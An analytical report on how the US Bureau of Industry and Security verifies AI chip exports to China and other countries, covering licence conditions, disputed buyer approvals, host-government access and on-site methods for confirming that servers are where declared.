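| Condition | Who vouches for it | Prescribed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform as described | An independent US laboratory | Yes, of a sample from every shipment, in the United States |
| Exports will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US customers | The exporter, with supporting data | None |
| China and Macau receive no more than half as much computing power from that chip as US customers | The exporter, with sales figures | None |
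| No military or restricted party will receive or remotely use the chips | The exporter | None |
| The recipient vets its customers | The recipient describes its procedures, and the exporter submits them | None |
| The site is physically secure | The exporter describes the security | None |
| BIS knows who the planned remote users are | The recipient names them, and the exporter submits the list | None |

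The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It chooses the sample itself and measures features such as processing performance and memory bandwidth. The test should prevent an exporter from passing off a more powerful chip as an H200, but it gives no information about the buyer.

BIS can check the supply conditions from company records. The volume limit is cumulative, counting from the first US shipments of the chip to the date of the application. A manufacturer that wanted to send 500,000 H200s to China would therefore need to have shipped at least a million to US customers.

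The conditions on the recipient are much harder to confirm from a distance. The list of remote users has to include customers located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud provider must also promise not to transfer the weights (learned numbers) of models trained on the chips to users that the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. To test either commitment, an officer would need to see customer accounts and usage logs, and might need technical help to interpret them. Site security is easier to inspect, but someone has to visit the site to do it.

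The Bureau of Industry and Security has committed to routinely confirming relevant parts of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate". That could mean a pre-license check, a visit after delivery, or just a review of documents in Washington. The rule also allows case-by-case review if the exporter promises to submit the certification before shipment, so the agencies can approve an application before they have all the assurances.

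BIS estimated that the additional applications would take exporters about 28 hours a year in total, or 17 minutes per application. The 17 minutes reflects a standard estimate for the application form, but it seems too short to describe a data centre's security, customer vetting and remote users.

### The disputed approvals

Commerce cleared New Matrix, one of the Chinese companies that passed its review, to assemble H200s into servers. When reporters visited the company's address in November 2026, they found an unfinished space in a Beijing industrial park with wires hanging from the ceiling, according to the Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. New Matrix was not in the building directory, and the park's property managers had no record of it.

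New Matrix was 17 months old when the article appeared, so it was probably less than a year old when BIS approved it. Chinese corporate records link its owners to a private equity fund that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) identifies the fund as Wise Road. Two analysts who examined the records told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for companies associated with the fund.

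The reporters also found an empty office at the listed address of a second approved company, Maginfra, and staff at the building did not know the company. Maginfra shares patents and personnel with Inspur, a server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the investigation.

These findings do not prove diversion. A young company may register one address and work at another, and its office may have changed since the review. Ties to a blacklisted company do not automatically make a buyer ineligible either. BIS had adopted a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but had suspended it until 9 November 2026. Still, a pre-license check is supposed to find empty offices and untraceable companies, and either should have led to further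 questions.

New Matrix's role also shows a weakness in the January conditions. The requirements on site security and customer vetting apply to the ultimate consignee. If an application listed New Matrix only as an assembler between Nvidia and a data centre, the exporter may not have had to describe security at New Matrix's premises, even though thousands of chips could pass through them.

#### How many chips BIS approved

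The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence records under the Export Control Reform Act (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). BIS normally keeps these records confidential, so outsiders had little chance to examine the buyers earlier. Two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, had reviewed Nvidia's first H200 licence by March but could not disclose the details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

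The records show approvals for 879,868 chips, comprising 579,868 Nvidia H200s and 300,000 AMD chips, across all the approved Chinese buyers. These chips had not necessarily shipped. The entries read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and the BIS summary dates from 11 May 2026 (J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026)). In February, a senior Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Appel (2026), in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*, therefore overstated what the records show by reporting that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to the Chinese military.

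Four approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and Alibaba are among the largest buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, together about a quarter of the total. Some recipients were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The list is also separate from BIS's definition of a military end user, so a company can be on it without breaching the January conditions.

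#### Whether anyone visited the buyers

It is unclear whether a US officer visited New Matrix, Maginfra or any of the other buyers before BIS approved them. It seems more likely that nobody went to New Matrix's listed address, because if an officer did go, either the office looked different then or the agencies approved the company despite what the officer saw.

Every application in the records was rated "low" for diversion risk, according to Mark's (2026) blog post *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, which links to a summary on the committee Democrats' website. If the exporters supplied that rating, it is weak evidence. If it came from BIS, reviewers rated a company with no traceable office as low-risk, which would be a much more serious failure. Mast has called New Matrix and Maginfra possible smuggling fronts.

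Nvidia's role in vetting buyers is also disputed. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the licence terms (Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*). When lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December, he named the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, as the person responsible for export compliance and customer checks, according to Mark. Teter had also helped obtain the H200 licences.

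A shortage of officers does not explain a lack of visits. The records cover 21 applications, and about two dozen companies received licences. Officers average 136 checks a year each, so the two in Beijing could have visited two dozen addresses in about five weeks. The Chinese government's control over visits is a more plausible obstacle. But BIS did not need China's permission to read the corporate records that led analysts to suspect New Matrix, and it could have held the company's application until an officer could visit its office.

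## Getting permission to visit from the host government

US law lets BIS agents execute warrants and make arrests, but they cannot use those powers in another country without its government's consent. An export control officer therefore needs permission from both the host government and the company to inspect a data centre abroad. If the government objects, the inspection may never happen, even if the company would welcome it.

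The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS activities conducted outside the United States* (2020), which is section 734.11 of the EAR, requires officials to act with due care abroad, coordinate with other US agencies and respect US international agreements. They must also follow the host country's laws "to the extent possible". In practice, officers have very little room to act against a host's wishes, though a literal reading of that phrase allows some. This is because they work from embassies and consulates, and a government that objects to their conduct can have them sent home.

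The officer does have leverage. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, which is Commerce Department advice for exporters, warns that if BIS cannot verify a company, or someone prevents the check, BIS may examine the company's licence applications more closely. It may also put the company on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy a check could not confirm, or on the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. These measures are a serious threat to a cloud provider that plans to buy chips every year, but a front company that has already received its only order can ignore them.

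### How an officer arranges a visit

Before the officer sets a date, a specialist in the United States notifies the foreign government, the company or both, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit of Russia-related checks. Some checks evidently begin with a notice to the company alone.

The specialist also asks the exporter for its paperwork, so the exporter, the buyer and the host government may all know about a visit before the officer sets out. An exporter that is part of a smuggling scheme can use that knowledge to warn its customer.

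How much warning a company gets before a visit depends mainly on the host government. If an officer only needs the company's agreement, a few days' notice may be enough. If a ministry has to approve the visit, approval can take weeks or months. Since 2022, BIS policy has treated a delay of more than 60 days as unacceptable.

An operator that had sent its servers elsewhere could use the sixty days' notice to bring some back, borrow similar ones or fill the racks with empty cases. An eight-chip server weighs well over 100 kilograms, but a lorry can carry dozens of them. Advance notice has less effect on the other parts of a check. An operator cannot add a megawatt of electrical capacity to an office building in two months, and inspectors can still discover that a company does not exist.

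Some notice is also useful because the operator may need to clear the officer through security, find the delivery records and have a technician ready to open the racks. An officer could limit the harm from giving notice by sharing the address in advance but withholding the list of servers to be examined.

### The 2004 understanding with China

China is the best-documented case of a government controlling these visits. For years before 2004, Chinese authorities frustrated US teams' attempts to check whether computers licensed for civilian use had gone to the military, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). The article reports a speech by Kenneth Juster, then the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS.

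In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce reached the End-Use Visit Understanding and recorded it in an exchange of letters. *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), a US government summary, describes it as a set of procedures for visits, with a mechanism for consultation when other problems came up, but does not give the procedures. The American side presented the understanding as a way to increase high-technology sales to China.

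That October, Juster said countries could expect more flexible licensing if they allowed end-use checks, but not if they refused or obstructed them. He told reporters that US teams were now visiting Chinese sites on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversion. That result deserves little weight, because the understanding was six months old and the Chinese government knew in advance where and when the teams would visit.

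Within two years, in April 2006, the two ministries reviewed the understanding and said that they continued to regard its "full implementation" as essential to civilian high-technology trade, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). Their emphasis on full implementation suggests that the understanding was not yet working well. They also agreed to set up a working group on high-technology trade.

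China may not have been responsible for every missed visit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened*, published in March 2006, found that nobody had carried out the post-shipment verifications that BIS had made a condition of approving five licences for China. The inspector general recommended that BIS make its own enforcement staff track such conditions, which suggests that at least part of the fault lay with the US government.

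#### Approval and the 180-day limit

A later congressional review gives more detail on the terms. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released it in December 2023 (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023)). The review was hostile and accused BIS of allowing an almost unrestricted flow of technology to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party.

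The House 90-day review complained that US officers needed Chinese approval for each check and had to carry it out within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries they could visit up to five years afterwards, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach to Preventing PRC Access*. The review called on Commerce to renegotiate the understanding with China or restrict exports there further.

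The 180-day limit is severe for AI servers, which stay useful for several years. An operator could pass a visit in the fifth month and sell the servers in the seventh, with no risk of a second check on that shipment. The limit also rules out many of the shipments BIS might choose to check. If exports are spread evenly over the year, about half of those found in a specialist's 12-month search are already too old for a visit in mainland China.

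The Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits, and its officials generally accompany the US officer. An employee who knows that some of the servers went to a military institute is unlikely to mention it in front of them. Their presence helps the officer somewhat, because a company will find it harder to turn away its own government. But the officer also has to check the end-user statement in front of the ministry that signed it.

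### The policy of October 2022

By 2022, visits to mainland China had nearly stopped. Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, later told the Senate that before October 2022 China "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years" (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)). China had largely closed its borders during the pandemic, which probably explains some of the gap.

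BIS responded on 7 October 2022, the same day that it released the first AI chip controls. Its assistant secretary for export enforcement issued a memorandum, *Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks*. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a law firm's account, describes the procedure:

1. BIS requests a check, and the host government has 60 days to let it happen.
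2. If the government has not done so by then, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
3. Once the company is on that list, the government has another 60 days.
4. If BIS still cannot make the check, it begins the interagency process of adding the company to the Entity List.

A company could therefore go from no listing to the Entity List in a little over four months. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote whether to add a company. Removing one requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can keep it on the list. A government that wants to protect a company has good reason to act before the second period ends.

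The two periods add up to 120 days, so BIS would have to request a visit within 60 days of shipment for both to end before the 180-day limit on visits. If BIS asks later, the ministry may be able to delay until the shipment is too old to inspect. The company could still be put on a list, but the officer would have lost the chance to see the goods.

#### Listing a company for what its government does

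The Bureau of Industry and Security also had to change the Export Administration Regulations, because the Entity List was for companies involved in activities contrary to US interests, or at risk of becoming involved. A company whose government blocks a visit may have done nothing wrong. The bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) therefore states that a company can pose a significant risk through circumstances outside its control, such as a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation".

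The same rule added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List. They included the large memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, ShanghaiTech University, two other universities and several small optics and laser companies. BIS removed nine others after verifying them.

The rule does not give the reason for each of the 31 listings. An officer may have found nobody at the address, the ministry may have refused to schedule a visit, or the company may have been unable to produce the goods. Akin Gump pointed out that a company could not tell which of these applied to it, or therefore whether the second 60-day period had begun. Companies already on the list because of their government's refusal had until 6 December 2022.

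#### What China and Russia did next

China began to cooperate before that date. In the first week of December, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, reported a "change in attitude" at the Ministry of Commerce (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)). Soon afterwards, BIS removed 27 entities it had verified from the Unverified List and, in the same round of decisions, added dozens of Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, according to the law firm note *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. In August 2023, BIS removed 27 more Chinese parties from the Unverified List, a few days before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing.

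Kurland said there were more than 130 checks in China in the first year of the policy. In Russia's case, by contrast, BIS moved nine companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List on 16 December 2022, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. Kurland said BIS eventually moved all the Russian companies on the Unverified List.

### Whether the threat of listing worked

The policy probably got officers back into China. The ministry's attitude changed within two months of an explicit deadline, and it could resolve the cases of companies that stood to lose access to US goods by allowing visits. Russia had much less to gain from cooperating because the United States had already cut off most of the technology Russian companies wanted.

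China also abandoned most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, so some visits might have resumed without any threat. The claim that no visits took place beforehand may also be wrong. Of the nine companies that BIS removed from the Unverified List on 7 October, seven had joined it only in February 2022, according to Akin Gump. BIS says that it had verified them. Either it did so without visiting, or China allowed some visits earlier in 2022 and Kurland's statement was too sweeping. If there were visits, an Unverified List entry was enough to get some companies checked before BIS added the threat of the Entity List.

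The number of post-shipment verifications selected for China and Hong Kong nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which also suggests a real increase, although the number fell somewhat the next year. The difference between these figures and Kurland's 130 is not the number for Hong Kong, because the 130 counts completed checks rather than selected ones and may include pre-license checks.

The additional visits were not necessarily better, because the policy sets a deadline for access but does not change the escort, the advance notice or the 180-day limit. China could satisfy the policy by letting an officer into the building on day 59. Kurland gave the number of checks completed, 130, but not how many found missing goods, which I would want to know before treating the number as a success for enforcement.

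The threat of listing is also less effective against some of the companies that matter most. Listing would do little more harm to a company that is already on the Entity List. A buyer of AI servers in mainland China already needs a licence, so listing would mainly reduce its chance of getting the next one.

### Access to China in 2025 and 2026

The figures from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General stop in September 2024, before BIS began approving H200s for China, but they show that access was not the only obstacle. The office blamed poor oversight within BIS for the 23 selected verifications that never took place. BIS managers learned from the auditors that these checks had been missed. The office's first recommendation was that supervisors confirm that specialists had notified the officers. Some requests may therefore never have reached an officer, let alone the Chinese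 government.

The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million in total, roughly the price of six AI servers. The public version of the audit blacks out what the goods were.

In its May 2026 reply, BIS promised to report the outcomes of verifications regularly to the assistant secretary. It criticised the previous administration's enforcement but did not mention any difficulty getting permission from China. This omission is only weak evidence that access continued, because the audit was about BIS's own management.

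The International Trade Administration's guide, which refers to rules from December 2024, still includes the threat behind the 2022 policy, that preventing a check can lead to a listing. China may not have believed it. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, Washington suspended the rule on companies half owned by listed parties. The suspension did not concern visits, but it showed that Washington would give up Entity List measures in exchange for other things. An official in Beijing considering whether to refuse a visit then had less reason to fear a listing four months after the refusal.

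Chinese law can also limit what an officer learns during a visit. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. BIS officers are law-enforcement agents, so a manager who showed them customer accounts or usage logs might break the law, even if the Ministry of Commerce had approved the visit. Showing them the serial numbers on a rack is probably less of a problem.

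The H200 approvals make these problems more pressing. The 150,000 chips approved for Tencent alone would fill 18,750 eight-chip servers. If the 180-day limit still applies, the two officers in Beijing would have six months from each shipment to inspect them. But BIS is in a stronger position than it was in 2022, because it can refuse the next licence without putting anyone on a list.

### Hong Kong

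The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, but BIS has had a separate officer in Hong Kong since 2004. Checks seem to have continued in the city while the mainland was closed to them. BIS selected 146 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2021 and 2022, when, according to Kurland, China allowed none. Most of these were probably in Hong Kong, although BIS may have done some mainland checks late or closed them as unverified.

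Refusal by the Hong Kong government was not the problem in the cases the auditors describe. The 2006 audit found that BIS had wasted checks there on goods that could go on to the mainland without a licence, instead of checking goods that needed one. Twenty years later, the audit of Russia-related checks described a shipment's supposed final recipient in Hong Kong, a company that did not answer the request for a visit and had no premises in the city. Even with full access to Hong Kong, an officer could only have reported that the company was missing.

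A company in Hong Kong can be little more than a registration and a borrowed address, and servers containing AI chips may pass through a warehouse there for a few days on their way to the mainland. By the time an officer has arranged a visit, the servers could be in Shenzhen, where different rules on access apply.

### South-East Asia, the Gulf, India and Taiwan

A resident officer indicates some consent from the host government, which has to accept the posting. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, India and Taiwan each have one. Malaysia and Thailand do not, and are covered by an officer who travels from Singapore. A government that accepts an officer may still not agree to every visit. It may allow checks on small distributors but be less willing to allow one at a large data centre in which it has invested.

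The United States has long sought cooperation from most of these places. In his 2004 speech, Juster listed Hong Kong, Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Taiwan and the Emirates among the shipping hubs in a US initiative against illegal transshipment, and said their authorities wanted to keep such trade out of their ports. His remark about the authorities was a diplomatic compliment, and it is much too old to show what they allow now.

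Near the end of the Biden administration, BIS enforcement chief Matthew Axelrod listed new bilateral agreements with the European Union, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. None of these is among the places where BIS worries most about diverted AI chips. The agreements cover enforcement cooperation in general, so they do not necessarily give officers a right to visit. Governments without such an agreement may still cooperate.

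#### Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. The requirement could help control servers that arrive in Malaysia and leave again, as the 27 in the EarthMade case allegedly did. But it relies on the exporter to declare them, and a smuggler who lied to an American manufacturer would presumably lie to Malaysian customs too. It also doesn't cover servers that stay in Malaysia for a Chinese customer to use remotely.

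Singapore's government told its parliament in early 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It added that it expected companies to take those controls into account and would not tolerate the use of Singapore to evade them. This leaves a fair amount of room to cooperate. Under Singaporean law, the government can investigate a company for deceiving its supplier, and the police can enter premises and seize records, which the US officer cannot do.

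In Thailand, visiting the company named as the end user in an attempted order for 500 servers would have required that company's consent and perhaps the government's.

The November 2026 rule improves the American position in all three countries. Before it, an officer who wanted to see a Malaysian-owned data centre could only threaten to list it. Now, unless the buyer has a US parent, BIS can refuse to license the servers until someone has visited. Juster described this bargain in 2004. A government that wants AI data centres has a much stronger reason to accept it before the servers arrive than afterwards.

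#### The United Arab Emirates, India and Taiwan

Exports of advanced AI chips to the Emirates have required a licence since 2023, so BIS has been able to bargain over access there for longer. When the Commerce Department approved a large purchase by the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. A company that depends on further approvals has a stronger incentive to admit an officer than the smaller traders in Dubai's free zones, who may need only one shipment.

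India made a bargain similar to China's. In 2004 it agreed to measures to prevent the diversion of US technology, and the United States relaxed its licensing for Indian space programmes and for power plants at safeguarded nuclear facilities. BIS planned to post an officer to New Delhi that October. In 2007, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Exports Controls for India Should Continue to Be Closely Monitored* listed the arrangement for end-use checks between the Commerce Department and an Indian ministry among its concerns, but the details are in an appendix classified as confidential. The arrangement suggests that officers in India, as in China, have had to work through a ministry.

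The United States has no embassy in Taiwan, so the Bureau of Industry and Security bases its officer at the American Institute in Taiwan, which handles unofficial relations. The posting was new when Axelrod spoke. Taiwanese companies build a large share of the world's AI servers, so an officer in Taipei may be more useful for obtaining delivery records from manufacturers than for inspecting data centres. The officer in Singapore could use those records to decide which buildings to visit.

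### The host governments' case

Governments have reasonable grounds for wanting control over these visits. The officer is a foreign law-enforcement agent inspecting a local company's property, often bought in compliance with local law. The server being inspected may never have been in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to some goods made abroad. Few governments would let another country's agents carry out such inspections without permission, and the United States probably wouldn't either. China now requires licenses for some of its own exports, including some rare earths, and could ask to send officials to American factories on the same grounds.

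The American reply is that buying the chips is voluntary, so a buyer who accepts controlled goods also accepts the conditions attached, and a government that refuses visits can expect fewer licences. This argument is convincing before a sale but weaker when BIS wants to inspect servers that needed no licence, because the buyer has already paid and may never have agreed to an inspection.

Commercial secrecy is a harder objection to answer. A visitor to a data centre can learn how much capacity it has, how the operator cools it and perhaps who the customers are. The visitor's government also has close ties to competing American cloud companies. An officer who only wants to match serial numbers can avoid seeing most of this information. But the November 2026 rule makes the identity of remote customers relevant to licensing, so officers will have more reason to ask about customers, which is the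 information operators and governments most want to protect.

China can also complain of unequal treatment, since all 31 organisations added to the Unverified List in October 2022 were Chinese. But if the House review is right, the terms of the visits favour China, which gets a 180-day limit on checks, while other countries accept them for up to five years.

Companies have the strongest complaint, because one that has asked for a visit can still lose access to US technology if a ministry does not reply to an email. BIS answers that it lists companies according to risk, whoever is at fault, and that it cannot rule out diversion if it cannot check where the goods are. That is a defensible reason to stop sales to a company. But BIS is also deliberately penalizing the company to put pressure on its government, which works only to the extent that the government cares about that company.

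## Confirming on site that the chips are there

On site, the officer has to compare the hardware with the paperwork. According to a January 2004 GAO review, BIS guidelines from the early 2000s made inspecting the goods, or the records of what had happened to them, an agent's most important responsibility. The agent had to determine whether the goods were at the site, whether the company could account for the whole shipment and was using the equipment as the licence stated, and whether anything looked improper or the company's answers were evasive.

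GAO reviewed 428 checks made in countries of concern from fiscal 2000 to 2002 and found that agents had rated 62 of them favorable without seeing the item, more than one in six of the favorable ratings. Some of the items were portable, consumable or already part of another product. An AI server is none of these, so an officer who cannot see one should ask for a very good explanation.

The guidelines set out what to establish but mostly did not specify how. The method matters a great deal for AI servers because a fake can pass some tests and fail others.

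### Preparing the file and the sample

The documents that specialists try to collect from the exporter help the officer on site. The licence conditions give the officer questions to ask. The bill of lading gives the delivery address and the number of crates, and the invoice gives the model and quantity. Pictures and specifications help the officer recognise a model they have never seen.

Serial numbers are probably the most useful item, but the inspector general does not list them among the examples of what specialists request. An invoice or packing list may include them. If not, the officer should get them from the exporter or the server maker rather than the operator, who could copy the numbers from whatever is in the racks.

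A server has a serial number on its case, and the chips or boards inside have their own. A shipment of 2,107 eight-chip servers has 2,107 case numbers and up to 16,856 chip numbers. The server maker should know which chips it put in which case. An officer can use that record to detect an operator that has kept the cases and sold the chips.

Before leaving the office, the officer should also pick the servers to examine at random from the exporter's list, and keep the selection private until arrival. If the operator chooses the servers, it will show ones it still has.

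It also helps to bring a copy of the licence conditions, because only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia had one. When GAO asked a company in India for the conditions, it produced its sales contract instead. Many AI servers were exported without a licence and so have no conditions attached. The officer can only check these against the declared user, address and use.

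### Counting the servers and matching the numbers

The officer starts by walking through the whole site and counting every server of the model in question. The officer should do this in one pass, since an operator with two halls could otherwise move servers from one to the other. A mismatch between the count and the invoice is a reason to ask questions, but a match proves little. An operator with 3,000 identical servers from several deliveries could have sold 500 and still have enough to match the invoice for the shipment under review.

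The officer then asks the operator to find each server on the random list, and compares its serial number with the exporter's record. Photographing each server in its rack makes it harder for the operator to present the same machine twice under different labels.

Some mismatches will be innocent, because chips fail and the manufacturer replaces them. If an officer examines 58 servers containing 464 chips and the manufacturer has replaced 1 percent of the chips under warranty, four or five will have unexpected numbers. The operator should have a repair record for each replacement, and the manufacturer can confirm it.

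Servers can also move for legitimate reasons. GAO described a check in India where agents could not inspect the whole shipment because the company had sent a computer to its office in another city. The best response is to visit the second address on the same trip, before anyone can move servers there from the first address.

### What each test proves

The table ranks the tests roughly from weakest to strongest. The times are estimates for one server that is already in place and don't include the time to reach it.

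| Test | What a pass establishes | How a false server could still pass | Time | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label on the case | A box with the right number is there | Someone has moved or copied the label | 1 to 2 minutes | Access to the racks |
| Open the case | The parts look right | The parts are broken, older or imitation | 20 to 60 minutes | A technician, and a shutdown |
| Power on the machine | It works as a computer | It contains fewer or weaker chips | 5 to 15 minutes | Electricity and a technician |
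| Read the chips' identifiers with software | The reported model and numbers match | The operator has altered the software | 2 to 5 minutes if already running | An administrator's login |
| Obtain a signed reply from each chip | A genuine chip replied | The chip is elsewhere, connected by a network | 5 to 10 minutes | A login and the manufacturer's certificates |
| Run a workload and measure the power | Hardware of the right class is working in the room | Similar chips from another shipment have taken its place | 15 to 30 minutes | A server free of customers' work |

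An officer who checks only labels can be deceived, because labels can be removed and put on other machines. In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors. One of the three defendants has pleaded guilty, and the company's co-founder denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

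An officer who opens a server's case can confirm that it isn't empty, count the chips and perhaps read their labels. NVIDIA (2023) states in a guide to finding serial numbers that all its graphics processors, the type of chip it sells for AI, have a printed label, usually with a bar code. But in an eight-chip server, the chips sit under large heat sinks, and a technician may have to remove parts before anyone can see the labels. Few operators will want to do this to dozens of machines that cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

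Software is much faster. If the server is running, a technician can get the serial number of every Nvidia chip inside by running one command in nvidia-smi, a program that comes with the chip's driver. Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_serial*, a page for programmers, describes this number as "globally unique" to the board. Several chips on one board may share it, according to Nvidia's manual for the program, so the officer should also record the identifier that the program lists for each chip.

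The technician can often get the same serial numbers from the management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that administrators use to manage the server remotely. This is useful when a customer rents the whole machine and the operator cannot log in to it. But some servers have no such controller, and some controllers cannot list the chips' serial numbers.

The operator controls the computer that displays all this. Someone with an administrator's login could replace nvidia-smi with a short script that prints the numbers on the exporter's list. The officer could avoid this by starting the server from a drive brought from the embassy, but few operators would let a foreign agent plug a drive into a customer's machine.

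A signed reply is harder to forge. The officer sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The officer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. This technique, called attestation, already exists at chip level. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes using it as the basis for a method of locating chips. Without such a method, a server in Kuala Lumpur could pass the officer's number to a real chip in Shenzhen and return the signed reply. Unplugging the network cable during the test prevents this, provided the server has no hidden wireless link.

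In a workload test, a technician runs a calculation with a known answer while the officer times it and watches the rack's power meter. A server with eight H200s should draw several kilowatts more under load than when idle. A chip elsewhere could do the calculation, but it would not raise the power reading in the room. The test confirms the type of hardware but does not show which shipment it came from, so the officer still needs the identifiers.

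A running chip can also give evidence of its past use. The software interface in NVIDIA's *Device Queries* includes a function that returns the total time the chip's driver has been loaded. A chip reported to have been running in a data centre for eight months should show about 5,800 hours. If it shows 40, it was probably in a box for most of that time, or the operator installed it shortly before the visit.

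On most visits, it would be sensible for the officer to read labels and software identifiers on the whole sample and run a workload on a handful of servers chosen on the spot. An officer with a day or two of training and a cooperative technician could do this. About two-thirds of the agents who answered a survey for GAO's 2004 review found it easy to assess compliance with licence conditions for digital computers, although more than three-quarters had received no training in electronics. The survey is old and covered 26 people. For a harder check in 2003, of chipmaking tools in China, the Commerce Department sent engineers who had received a day's training on the equipment. It could do the same for a very large AI data centre.

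### Warehouses, data centres and rented racks

In a warehouse, the officer can easily count crates and read labels without disturbing customers. Stronger tests are difficult there because an eight-chip server can need about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary socket supplies. The operator may be able to run one server at a time on a suitable circuit, so the officer should insist on choosing that server and watching staff uncrate it.

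Storing AI servers for months is suspicious in itself because they are expensive and their chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. At the roughly $280,000 per server that EarthMade allegedly paid, 2,107 servers would cost about $590 million. Construction delays might explain why servers are still in crates, and the officer can check by inspecting the building. In the Super Micro case, the alleged replicas were in warehouses, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

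A working data centre is the best place for software tests, since the servers are already on. Opening cases and running workloads are more disruptive, because the operator has to take machines away from paying customers. The officer can also check the building's electricity meter. At full load, 2,107 servers would draw about 21 megawatts before cooling, so an operator whose site drew only 3 megawatts would need to explain the difference. Small losses would not show up on the meter, though. If 5 percent of the servers were missing, the load would fall by about 1 megawatt, well within the normal variation as customers start and stop jobs.

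Many companies rent rack space in a building that somebody else runs. The landlord controls the doors and electricity, while the tenant controls the machines, so the officer needs cooperation from both. The landlord's own records of deliveries, power use and people entering the building are useful evidence. The officer should get those records and the lease directly from the landlord, because prosecutors in the Super Micro case also allege that the defendants helped produce false leases to make it look as if their customer had room for the servers.

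When chips are in rented racks, agents may be tempted to visit the tenant's office instead, which may be an hour away from the racks. Of the 428 checks GAO reviewed, agents carried out 104 at the importer's premises instead of the end user's, and they rated 57 of those favorable.

### Questions to ask and evidence to keep

The officer should ask what the servers are doing and compare the answer with the machines' own readings. NVIDIA's management library, the software underlying nvidia-smi, shows how busy each chip is at that moment. If a manager claims the servers are training a large model around the clock, but most of the sampled chips are idle, the officer has good reason to ask more questions.

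The officer can also ask about control of the hardware, including who has administrator access, who pays for the electricity, which servers have left the building for repair and whether the company plans to sell any. Answers to all the officer's questions are voluntary. Agents have not always asked even the basic questions. Nine of the 25 companies in GAO's 2004 review reported that US officials neither asked about compliance with licence conditions nor tried to verify it.

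The officer should take the photographs personally. According to the television station KEYT, one of the manufacturer's own auditors in the Super Micro case allegedly enjoyed entertainment the customer had paid for instead of going to the warehouse, and received photos and videos of the staged servers.

A good file would contain the random list, the serial numbers found, photographs of the labels and racks, saved output from the software tests, and a note of anything the operator refused to allow. It should also state which test the officer used on each server. Without that, a supervisor in Washington cannot tell whether the officer read labels or ran the machines.

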